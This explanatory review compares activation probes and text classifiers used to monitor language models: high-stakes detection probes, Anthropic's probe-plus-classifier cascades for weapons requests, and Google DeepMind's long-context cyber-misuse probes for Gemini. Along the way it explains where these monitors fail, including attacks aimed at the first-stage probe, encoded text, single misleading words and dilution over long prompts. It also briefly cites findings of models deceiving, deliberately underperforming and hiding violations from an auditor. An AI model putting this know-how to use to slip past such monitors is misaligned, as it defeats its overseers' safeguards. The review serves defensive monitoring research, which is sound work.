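The synthetic messages averaged 99 tokens and were all single turns, so the test sets differ from them in length and structure as well as in subject. The test sets also differ far more from the training data in word frequency than held-out synthetic messages do. The researchers compared designs using separate development examples from the first four datasets. They had none for Mental Health and Aya Redteaming, so these two are the stricter tests.

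The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages and averaged 0.916 on the six outside datasets. It was 0.95 on Anthropic HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming. The longest texts average only about 800 tokens, so the result is little evidence of how the probe would perform on the much longer contexts where Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini later failed.

The probes did worst relative to the text monitors on Mental Health, where nearly all the monitors beat them. The probes raised false alarms on very short posts such as "What's the schedule?" and on long accounts of depression in which some sentences described ways of coping. On ToolACE, they missed high-stakes cases whose importance depended on where the model was being used. For example, a request for a stock price is routine in most chats but may matter a great deal when an agent supplies live trading data to a financial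 company.

### Text monitors from 1 to 70 billion parameters

McKenzie and colleagues compared the probes with prompted and fine-tuned monitors built from Llama and Gemma models of several sizes. For the prompted monitors, they gave each model the conversation with two possible continuations, one calling it high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and computed a score from the log-probabilities of the two instead of having the model write out a verdict. For the fine-tuned monitors, they replaced the model's unembedding with a linear classifier and trained the whole network on the synthetic messages.

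The probes had a higher mean AUROC than every 1-billion-parameter monitor, both versions of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama. They scored lower than the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama and the prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. Some of these rankings are uncertain because the paper gives two values for the same prompted monitors. The prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama has 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, both above the probe's 0.916. The prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama has 0.877 and 0.916, so it is either clearly below the probe or level with it.

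Letting the monitors reason in writing raised the 12-billion-parameter Gemma's score from 0.908 to 0.959 but lowered the largest Llama's from 0.970 to 0.928. The smallest Llama, when reasoning in writing, failed to give a valid answer 77% of the time. Probes on smaller models remained useful, with a mean AUROC of 0.887 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.913 on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

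The claimed saving of six orders of magnitude comes from counting operations. McKenzie and colleagues count about 16,000 operations per token for the attention probe, half the figure that Guan and colleagues' formula gives. On this count, the 1-billion-parameter Llama needs about 120,000 times as many operations as the probe, the 8-billion-parameter Llama about a million times as many, and the largest about 8.5 million times as many. "Six orders of magnitude" therefore fairly describes the saving over the medium-sized monitors that the probes roughly matched in accuracy.

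This ratio applies only when Llama-3.3-70B is already processing the conversation, because it leaves out the computation needed to produce the activations. Running the model only for the probe, as in the replay experiments, would take more computation than running a medium-sized text monitor. The comparison also counts the largest monitor's full computation, although Llama-3.3-70B could in principle reuse its processing of the conversation if the question about stakes came at the end. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test how it would affect accuracy.

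The count also leaves out training, where the difference was small. Training a probe took up to two hours on one A100 processor once the activations were stored, and fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter monitor took about two hours on a faster H100.

### When high-stakes conversations are rare

At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best text monitor 55%, as mentioned earlier. What these rates mean for an operator depends on how common such conversations are. If p is their share of the traffic, the share of flags that are correct is

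precision = p·TPR / [p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR]

Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are high-stakes. The probe flags 43 of them and 999 of the other 99,900, so only 43 of its 1,042 flags are correct, a precision of 4.1%. The text monitor's precision is only slightly higher, at 5.2%. In a test set where half the cases are high-stakes, the same probe would have a precision of 98%. Balancing the classes leaves the TPR and FPR unchanged, but the resulting precision doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would face.

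Blocking every flagged conversation would turn away 999 ordinary users to stop 43 high-stakes conversations, many of which would also be legitimate. If the flags are used only to select conversations for a second monitor, a false alarm uses some computation and the user never notices it.

But the second monitor would never receive the 57 high-stakes conversations that the probe missed. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest that a first filter could run at a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, where the probe catches substantially more. The second monitor would then process roughly 20% to 40% of the traffic. This would reduce compute by a factor of 2.5 to 5 compared with running the second monitor on everything, which is much less than the millionfold difference in compute between the probe and the second monitor.

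### Sending the middle cases to a text monitor

McKenzie and colleagues tested a median-based cascade. It ranks all the conversations by probe score and, if the operator can check k% of them with a text monitor, sends the monitor those between percentiles 50 − k/2 and 50 + k/2. With k at 40, for example, the monitor receives every conversation from the 30th to the 70th percentile. The final score is the average of the probe's and monitor's scores for conversations sent to the monitor, and the probe's score alone for the rest.

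The median estimates the score at which the probe is most often wrong, and an operator can compute it from recent scores without labels. The researchers also tried sending the text monitor the cases with the highest or lowest scores, and using the larger of the two scores, or the text monitor's score alone, instead of the average. Choosing cases near the median and averaging the scores worked most consistently.

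Using the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama on 40% of cases gave the same mean AUROC as using it on all of them. When a monitor beat the probe on its own, the cascade typically matched that monitor's performance with a third to a half of the compute. Adding the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Gemma improved on the probe's score even though Gemma alone did worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. Adding the prompted version of the same Gemma lowered the score to well below the probe's. No cascade beat the best performance of the prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama.

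The rule suits the test data better than it would suit real traffic. Half the test cases are high-stakes, so the median score lies near the boundary between the two classes. If only one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary conversations. The text monitor would mostly check those, while most of the high-stakes ones would score above the 70th percentile and get no second check. An operator would do better to forward the highest-scoring conversations, but the study's measured saving of two to three times does not show how much that would save.

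### Adding examples from the service

An operator can also improve the probe with examples from its own traffic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on the four datasets with development data. They took the probe trained on synthetic messages and trained it for 20 more passes over a few development examples, half of them high-stakes. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any text monitor in the comparison. A probe trained only on the 256 development examples did worse, so the synthetic data still helped.

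McKenzie and colleagues did not also fine-tune the text monitors on the development examples, so the experiment does not show whether probes gain more from such data than text monitors do.

Finding a balanced set of 32 examples may also require reading many more than 32 conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, someone would have to read about 16,000 random conversations to find 16 high-stakes ones. Reading only the conversations the probe flags would cut this to about 390 at the precision calculated above, but would find only the kinds of high-stakes conversation the probe already detects.

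Describing the expected traffic in the prompt used to write the training conversations may be an easier way to get some of the same benefit. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained high-stakes probes on Gemma-3-27B and tested them on four of the six datasets, leaving out Mental Health and Aya Redteaming. Four language models wrote the training conversations. When the prompt only defined the concept and gave one example, 590 conversations produced mean AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.90, depending on which model wrote them. Adding a paragraph about the kinds of conversation in the test data raised the range to 0.93–0.95.

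Adding training data helped less than using the more detailed prompt. With that prompt, probes trained on 80 conversations scored within about 0.02 of those trained on 590. Training on one kind of high-stakes conversation also helped probes detect others. When Checkervarty removed the conversations written for a particular test set, training on the rest still gave 95% of the improvement on that set. Probes still scored lowest on ToolACE, at 0.82, compared with at least 0.96 on the other three test sets.

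A probe trained on the test distributions averaged 0.98, so the remaining shortfall came from the synthetic data, not from a limit on what the activations contain. However, the general-prompt results reflect some information about the test data, because Checkervarty used labelled examples from the same sources to decide when to stop training.

### How far the probe generalises

Results on the outside test sets show that the probe works on new topics and formats. They are weaker evidence that it has learned what people mean by high stakes, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data. McKenzie and colleagues accept that the probe may have learned only GPT-4o's interpretation, and offer two replies.

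People mostly agree with GPT-4o's labels. The study's main contributors rated 20 examples from each test set, with two people rating each example. In 86.7% of cases, a person's rating fell on the same side of the high-low boundary as GPT-4o's, while two people agreed with each other 77.6% of the time. GPT-4o therefore seems a reasonable stand-in for a typical human rater. But even a probe that reproduced GPT-4o's labels perfectly would disagree with a person on about one case in eight, and on one in four in Aya Redteaming, where many prompts depend on cultural knowledge. The raters had also designed the task, so outside raters might agree less.

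The other reply is that GPT-4o's stakes ratings correlate with dangerous behaviour that other researchers had measured independently, but the evidence is mixed and does little to support the labels. Llama-3.3-70B was deceptive more often at higher stakes ratings on two datasets, one with scenarios that give the model a reason to lie and one with tests in which it can deliberately underperform. Two other datasets showed no clear relation between the ratings and deception. On a fifth, where the model could hide a possible rule violation from an auditor, deception became less common as the ratings rose. McKenzie and colleagues call these results unclear.

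Removing ambiguous cases also made the test easier. The researchers dropped every test example that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7, along with those below a confidence cutoff, which the paper gives as 8 in one place and 6 in another. A real service has to handle ambiguous conversations. The human agreement figures also come from the filtered sets, so people would probably agree less often on the removed cases.

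Single words could mislead the probe despite the filtering. McKenzie and colleagues wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand. In one, a user had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit and asked if this was wrong. The probe classified the prompt as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency". Jokes and ethical-sounding phrases such as "responsible money laundering" sometimes lowered the score of serious content. A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary.

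The probe learned more than a list of words, since a word-frequency classifier trained on the same synthetic data did far worse on the outside sets. The advantage was much smaller in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, which used inputs from the study's data, grouped by medical specialty. There, a probe had an AUROC of 0.945 and a word-based classifier 0.940. With thresholds chosen to keep false positives below 5%, the probe caught 50% of high-stakes inputs and the word-based classifier 38%. A combination of the two caught 64%, with slightly fewer false alarms than the probe alone, so each added information that the other lacked.

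These thresholds were also strict. With only 69 low-stakes inputs for calibration, being 95% confident that the false positive rate would stay below 5% meant setting each threshold at the highest score among them. The probe's actual rate was 1.0%. A larger calibration set could have justified a lower threshold, which would have caught more high-stakes inputs.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used part of the same synthetic dataset to train probes on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.996 on held-out synthetic messages, but none exceeded 0.774 on Anthropic HH-RLHF, where the original probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had reached 0.95. They suggest that model size explains the gap, but size alone seems unlikely to account for it, because McKenzie and colleagues averaged 0.887 across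 all six test sets with the same 8-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio also used fewer training messages, a different method for choosing the layer, and activations only from the words of the conversation, without the formatting tokens around them. They did not test these differences separately, so it isn't clear which of them matters.

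## Anthropic's probes for screening weapons-related exchanges

Anthropic uses a probe and a text monitor together to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a narrower target than high-stakes conversations. A flag stops the response, so every false alarm denies an ordinary user an answer. The false positive rate therefore has to be far below the 1% at which McKenzie and colleagues compared their detectors.

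Anthropic's first safeguard of this kind, Constitutional Classifiers, used separate language models to screen prompts and responses. The company trained them on synthetic examples generated from a constitution, a written set of rules about what the model may help with. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to the computation and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic began working on probes to reduce the added computation.

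### Reusing the main model's activations

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of classifying prompts with activations that the main model already computes. The study left out responses because a prompt classifier reads the same text as the main model and can reuse its computation, and because prompts contain most of the tokens a service processes.

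The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information on building biological weapons. Claude 3.5 models wrote the prompts from a constitution, and automated edits then varied their form. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 built from a fixed set of questions, some of them using edits that were not in the training data. Another 2,500 were prompts that red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had used to get harmful responses from a model. Many of the harmless test prompts were borderline, so the detectors should raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than in this test.

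Cunningham and colleagues trained a mean probe and reused its weights in a moving-average probe. This second probe applies the sigmoid to each token's raw score and reports the highest exponential moving average of the results, again with α = 0.5. The latest four tokens hold 94% of the weight, so a short dangerous passage counts almost as much in a long prompt as in a short one. Because the sigmoid limits each token's score to 1 before averaging, one token can raise the average from near zero to only about 0.5, two in a row to 0.75, and three to 0.875.

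A suffix probe instead adds an instruction after the prompt, asking whether the conversation contains information that enables biological harm, and reads the activation at the last token. The instruction makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at that position. But the main model also has to process the nearly 100-word instruction. Cunningham and colleagues put this extra computation at 3% of the main model's, though it would be close to 100% for a prompt no longer than the instruction.

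They also built partially retrained classifiers by keeping most of the main model unchanged and training a separate copy of its last layer, or last few layers, to complete the same instruction with "harmful" or "not". The copy branches off from the shared activations, so it doesn't affect the answers users receive.

For comparison, the researchers trained dedicated classifiers from the same model family, which needed about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the main model's computation.

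| Method | Assumed added computation, as a share of the main model's | Performance on the test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% (illustrative) | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | About level with the 25% classifier |

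The moving-average and suffix probes performed comparably to a classifier 2% of the main model's size. The study's summary describes linear probes in general this way, but the mean probe did worse than every dedicated classifier. The mean and moving-average probes share the same weights, so the gap in their performance comes entirely from how they combine the token scores.

The compute figures marked as illustrative are assumptions, because Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential and Cunningham and colleagues could not publish the true values. The 0.1% assumed for the probes is probably far too high, since a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B takes about 0.00001% of the operations the model needs to process a token.

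Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one. The partially retrained classifiers also had a much higher loss on synthetic data like their training set than dedicated, fully trained classifiers with the same test performance. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger model underneath helps the partially retrained classifiers generalise to unfamiliar prompts. A developer who chose between the methods by this loss would have rejected retraining a single layer, although it gave the best accuracy for the compute it used. The researchers trained each dedicated classifier on an amount of data proportional to its size, so more training might have improved these classifiers.

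### A measure for low false positive rates

The performance comparisons use log-space AUROC, which covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and spaces them logarithmically:

log-space AUROC = ½ ∫ TPR(10^u) du, from u = −3 to u = −1

Suppose a detector catches 40% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 60% at 1% and 90% at 10%, with straight lines between these points on the logarithmic scale. Its average TPR is 50% over the lower half of the range and 75% over the upper half, so its log-space AUROC is 62.5%. False positive rates between 0.1% and 1% cover half of the log-space range but less than 1% of the axis in an ordinary AUROC. Log-space values are also lower than ordinary ones. Random guessing gives about 2% instead of 50%, so a result of 60% or 70% can be far above chance.

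Cunningham and colleagues preferred this metric to the true positive rate at a single false positive rate because a single point is noisy. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a test with 1,000 harmless prompts would allow only one false alarm.

### What a cascade costs

The researchers then used each method as the first stage of a cascade. The second stage was a fully trained classifier as large as the main model, and any prompt that scored below the first threshold counted as harmless. They calculated the cost as

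total cost = cost of stage one + f × cost of stage two

where f is the fraction of harmless prompts that the first stage forwards. Harmful prompts are too rare in ordinary traffic to affect the total.

If the moving-average probe forwards 5% of prompts, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100%, or 5.1% of the main model's computation. If the retrained layer forwards the same share, the total is 9.25%. With a compute budget of 5%, the probe could forward 4.9% of prompts and the retrained layer only 0.75%. This explains why the probe was the best first stage for budgets below 5%, although the retrained layer generally did better when more compute was available. With either first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth as much computation as the large classifier alone, without a significant loss of performance.

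The assumed 0.1% makes little difference to the probe's result, since setting it to zero would only lower the total in the example from 5.1% to 5.0%. The assumed 4.25% for the retrained layer matters much more because it uses up most of a 5% budget.

At some thresholds the cascade did slightly better than the large classifier alone, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to uncorrelated errors between the probe and the classifier. Suppose the large classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, and the probe forwards 10% of harmless prompts and 99% of harmful ones. If their errors are independent, the cascade wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts and misses 1% of the harmful prompts the large classifier would have caught. If the harmless prompts the probe forwards include all the ones the large classifier wrongly flags, the cascade removes no false alarms.

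A prompt that gets past the probe never reaches the large classifier, so an attacker could exploit this design by targeting the probe. The study did not test such attacks. Its red-teamers had attacked Claude 3.5 models without knowing about the probes, which used activations from Claude 3 Sonnet models. Cunningham and colleagues say the detectors would need to be tested against attacks aimed at them before deployment.

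### Scoring a response as the model writes it

Anthropic ran such tests on a later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The earlier classifiers judged prompts and responses separately, but some responses look harmless without the prompt. The new system therefore uses exchange classifiers, which read each response together with the conversation that led to it.

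Anthropic's probe produces a score after every token of the response, so the system can stop the model partway through. Scoring every token makes training harder because each label describes a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless words before only one turns harmful. The shared opening then appears in training once with each label, and ordinary cross-entropy loss pushes the probe towards giving it a score of 0.5.

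Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They replaced each token's raw score, or logit, with the mean of the latest 16, written m(t) below. One misleading token could otherwise block a harmless response, because a single flag is enough to stop everything after it. They also weighted the loss at each position by the probe's own score there:

loss = Σ a(t)·L(t), where a(t) = exp(m(t)/τ) / Σ exp(m(i)/τ)

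L(t) is the cross-entropy loss at position t, and the constant τ, set to 1, determines how strongly the weights favour high scores.

In an exchange with four positions at which m is −4, −4, −4 and 2, the last position receives 99% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is 0.16, compared with 3.05 for a plain average, which would heavily penalise the low scores on the first three positions even if that opening is harmless. If the whole exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 2.11 and the plain average is 0.55, so the weighting almost quadruples the loss from one confident false alarm.

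Both changes reduced the attack success rate, and combining them worked best. In live use, the system replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number per conversation.

The probe uses activations from every layer. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against this all-layer version and more often against probes that used fewer layers. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* contrasts this design with Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, which use a single middle layer and monitor only inputs. A small external classifier would still need thousands of times as many operations as the all-layer probe.

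The probe still depends on text classifiers for training. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 scored the training exchanges, and the probe learned to reproduce those scores. Labels from the pipeline that generated the synthetic data worked about equally well. Training on more than about a quarter of the exchanges did not improve the probe.

### Combining the probe with a text classifier

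Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared the probe with two external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers whose work was not used in training. One classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other was based on an internal model about a third its size. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as many as the Haiku classifier. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests, even though the refusal rates on WildChat were equal.

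Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped many more attacks than either did alone. Averaging the two external classifiers helped much less. The researchers used the test set to choose the weights, which could exaggerate the gain, but equal weights did nearly as well.

The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other. The comparison used jailbreak attempts, so this is evidence that the probe and the Haiku classifier missed different attacks. The benefit of averaging their scores depends on how much their errors differ. If two detectors' errors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores multiplies the error variance by (1 + ρ)/2. Averaging would therefore reduce the variance by 5% at a correlation of 0.9 and by 25% at 0.5.

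The two detectors probably make different errors because an external classifier has to interpret the text itself, while the probe uses the main model's interpretation. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence for this. Probes trained on plain text had an AUROC of only about 60% on encoded text that the language model could not decode. Fine-tuning the model to decode the text raised the same probes' AUROC to as much as 98.85%, without retraining the probes.

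Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than outputs. The red-teaming results are compatible with this claim, but they are for the whole system rather than the probe alone. He et al. list attackers who optimise their prompts against the probe as an untested case.

The production system gives the probe a role in both stages. It scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the response is written and sends those above a threshold to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

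0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Reusing the probe's score in the final decision requires almost no extra computation and preserves evidence that the text classifier may lack. However, harmless exchanges reach the second stage because the probe scored them too high, and the formula counts that error again. If the probe's logit is 3, the final score is 0.3 when the classifier's logit is −3, and −0.6 when it is −5.

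A developer could also train a different probe for the second stage. The first stage needs a probe that misses few harmful cases at an acceptable false positive rate. A second-stage probe could instead score individual sentences for a language model that makes the decision. The developer should then evaluate this probe by how much it improves the language model's judgments. Sentence scores would provide more detail than the first stage's single number, but the language model might rely on them too heavily or treat two correlated probe scores as independent evidence.

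### Where the fortyfold saving came from

The paper compares four systems, with computation expressed relative to the earlier generation of classifiers.

| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation, separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
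| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier. A cascade of text classifiers without a probe, together with updated classifiers and more efficient inference, first reduced computation by a factor of 5.4. Adding the probe reduced it by a further factor of eight. The first step accounts for 83% of the computation saved and the probe for 17%.

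Most of the probe's share of the savings probably comes from replacing the small language model that used to read every exchange. In the production system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, which accounted for almost all of the 3.5 units of computation. Running the same classifier on all traffic would therefore take about 64 units. A model a third its size would take about 21, roughly three-quarters of the 27.8 units that the cascade without probes needed. This estimate assumes that computation is proportional to model size and that the systems processed similar traffic.

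In a separate experiment on the red-team data, a cascade of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computation. The reduction is larger than eightfold because the baseline here runs the Haiku classifier on every exchange.

Anthropic says the production system would add roughly 1% to computation "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". That is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the earlier generation's 23.7% is 0.8%. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the computation of a smaller main model.

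### Refusals and red-teaming

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a new system scores live traffic alongside the existing one. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. At these rates, the probe would send 55,000 of every million exchanges to the second stage, and the system would refuse 500, fewer than 1% of those escalated. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the flag rate is close to the false positive rate, but it does not measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

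Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, comparing it with the 0.38% published in 2025. The drop is only about a third when compared with the 0.073% that the paper reports for its own implementation of the earlier generation. Two systems without probes, the single exchange classifier and the cascade of text classifiers, had even lower refusal rates, at 0.038% and 0.036%. These differences are small and come from different periods, but they don't suggest that the probe reduced refusals.

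The evidence on missed attacks comes from red-teaming. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts, with payments of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. The paper defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. No attack got answers that detailed to all eight questions.

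One success in 198,000 attempts is a rate of 0.005 per thousand, the lowest of the four systems. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of the other three. Anthropic also changed the payments and replaced half of the target questions during the programme. The results are good evidence that the system is difficult to defeat, but they only weakly support the claim that it is more robust than the cascade without probes.

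All of these figures come from Anthropic, which designed the system, ran the bounty programme and measured the traffic. Outsiders can't repeat the measurements because they don't have the activations or the production data. In the paper, Anthropic thanks the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside bodies for attacking versions of the system, but the published rates come from Anthropic's own programme.

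### False alarms on harmless science

He and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, rebuilt the sliding-window probe on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They found that it often raised false alarms when harmless text contained technical terms from biology or chemistry. They attributed this partly to the weighted loss, which concentrates training on the highest-scoring positions and can teach the probe to rely on a few words.

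He and colleagues instead average the eight highest-scoring windows, so a high score needs support from several places in the text. They also penalise large differences among the scores of suspicious windows in harmless training examples. On the biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the AUROC only from 97.4% to 98.2%, but they report a 36% gain in the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

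The improved probe still has trouble distinguishing biology conversations that violate Anthropic's policy from those that don't. Its log-space AUROC on Llama was 96.0% when the harmless examples were general conversations from WildChat, but 68.3% on a test set where both the violating and harmless conversations were about biology. A threshold set on general conversation may therefore produce far more refusals for biologists than the average refusal rate suggests.

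The study also compared the improved probe with versions of the same models fine-tuned as classifiers. On Llama, the two scored about the same on biology, with log-space AUROCs of 82.2% and 82.4%, and the probe scored much higher on chemistry. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, the classifier scored 74.0% and the probe 66.5%. Among probes for chemistry, those that read each layer's feed-forward output before it was added to the residual stream scored 7 to 12 percentage points higher than those that read the residual stream itself.

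*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks on this newer model by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives. Anthropic still blocked virology and toxicology work that could also be used for harm. The change confirms that refusals within a single field can be a serious problem, though it doesn't measure the probe's performance.

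Even an accurate classifier protects only the exchanges it runs on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports Anthropic's disclosure that its biological classifiers had not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had already found during development that software faults sometimes let attacks through, however good the classifiers were. They recommend testing the whole serving system as well as the classifiers.

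## Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse in Gemini

Google DeepMind built probes for Gemini, Google's family of language models, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One difficulty was that a prompt to a current model can contain a million tokens but only one harmful sentence. Kramár and colleagues describe the work in a January 2026 study, which examines distribution shift in a production setting more closely than the studies discussed so far. Their probes use activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash and score only the user's input, so they cannot catch a harmful answer to a request that seems harmless.

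### Harmless questions that resemble attacks

Attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A student may ask how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software, and a programmer may ask a model to check code for vulnerabilities before releasing it. Kramár and colleagues call such requests hard negatives, meaning harmless examples that a detector easily mistakes for harmful ones. Ordinary coding prompts, which are far more common, also share some features with attack requests. A probe that responded only to security vocabulary would catch many attacks but would also flag many requests from defenders.

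The researchers kept several kinds of data out of training to find out how the probes would cope with them.

| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes, without coding | Yes, only coding |
| Short harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long harmless coding prompts | No | No | Yes |
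| Short attack requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack conversations over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts containing an attack request | No | No | Yes |
| Attack requests altered to evade detection (two sets) | No | No | Yes |

Each probe's threshold comes from the validation data. Much of the ordinary training traffic came from one Google product, and the validation and test traffic came from another. No prompt appears in more than one of the three splits.

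Kramár and colleagues made the long prompts by combining short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the attack requests used in training had fewer than 10,000. This change in length is far larger than the one in McKenzie and colleagues' tests.

### Averages and maxima over 900,000 tokens

Suppose a linear probe gives every token of an attack request a raw score of 5 and every other token a score of −2, and flags a prompt whose mean score is above zero. If a prompt has 50 tokens of each kind, its mean is 1.5 and the probe flags it. If the same 50 attack tokens appear in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean is −1.9996, almost the same as the −2 it would be without them, and the probe does not flag it.

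An attention probe can learn to give the attack tokens more weight, but the weights must still add up to 1. Suppose each attack token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one (a difference of 5 before the exponential). In the 100-token prompt, the attack tokens then hold 99% of the weight and the score is 4.95. In the long prompt, they hold less than 1% and the score is −1.94. The probe would need a ratio of about 18,000 to 1 to give them half the weight there, and training on short prompts doesn't teach it a ratio that large.

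Taking a maximum avoids the dilution. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, which turns it into a shorter vector y(j), and then computes

score = Σ (h = 1 to H) max over j of v(h)·y(j)

Each of the H heads scores every token with its own learned vector v(h), and the probe sums the highest score from each head. Adding ordinary tokens to a prompt cannot lower any of these maximums.

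But adding tokens can raise the chance of a false alarm if a single token scoring above the threshold is enough to trigger one. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 100 tokens then has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. Reducing the longer prompt's chance to 1% would require a chance of about one in 90 million per token. Scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent in practice, but a threshold set on short prompts can still be far too low for long ones.

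The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments is a compromise between averaging and taking a maximum. For each window of ten tokens, a rolling-attention probe computes an attention-weighted average,

m(t) = Σ a(j)·v(j) / Σ a(j), summed over the ten tokens ending at t

and reports the largest value of m(t). Here v(j) is a token's score and a(j) its attention weight, and the probe has ten heads by default. Dividing by the weights inside the window means that tokens elsewhere in the prompt cannot dilute the result. In the toy example, a window that falls inside the attack request scores 5 however long the prompt is. A single stray token with a score of 5 among nine with −2 gives −1.3 if all ten have equal weight, so it raises no alarm. The protection is incomplete, because the same stray token would bring the window to 4.6 if it also had 148 times the weight of its neighbours.

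### Results on long prompts

All the probes in this table trained without any long prompts.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The two averaging probes failed almost completely on long attacks. Both had done much better on short attacks, where the mean probe missed 13.7% and the attention probe 10.0%, so testing only on short prompts would not have revealed the problem. In one passage, Kramár and colleagues say that the attention probe raises too many alarms on long contexts, but in their results it flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the long attacks.

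Probes that took a maximum over single tokens, or over the few most recent ones, caught nearly every attack but flagged far more harmless prompts. The moving-average probe, which Anthropic had proposed for long inputs, flagged about one in seven harmless prompts. The rolling attention probe did well both at catching attacks and at avoiding false alarms.

The percentages correspond to a test set of 231 long attacks, although the paper lists a larger set elsewhere. The mean probe missed 229 of these attacks, the attention probe 203 and the selected probe seven. Seven misses in 231 are compatible with a true miss rate between about 1% and 6%. The gap between the selected probe and the two averaging probes is too large to be due to chance. The selected probe's advantage over prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, which missed 14 attacks (6.06%), is less certain.

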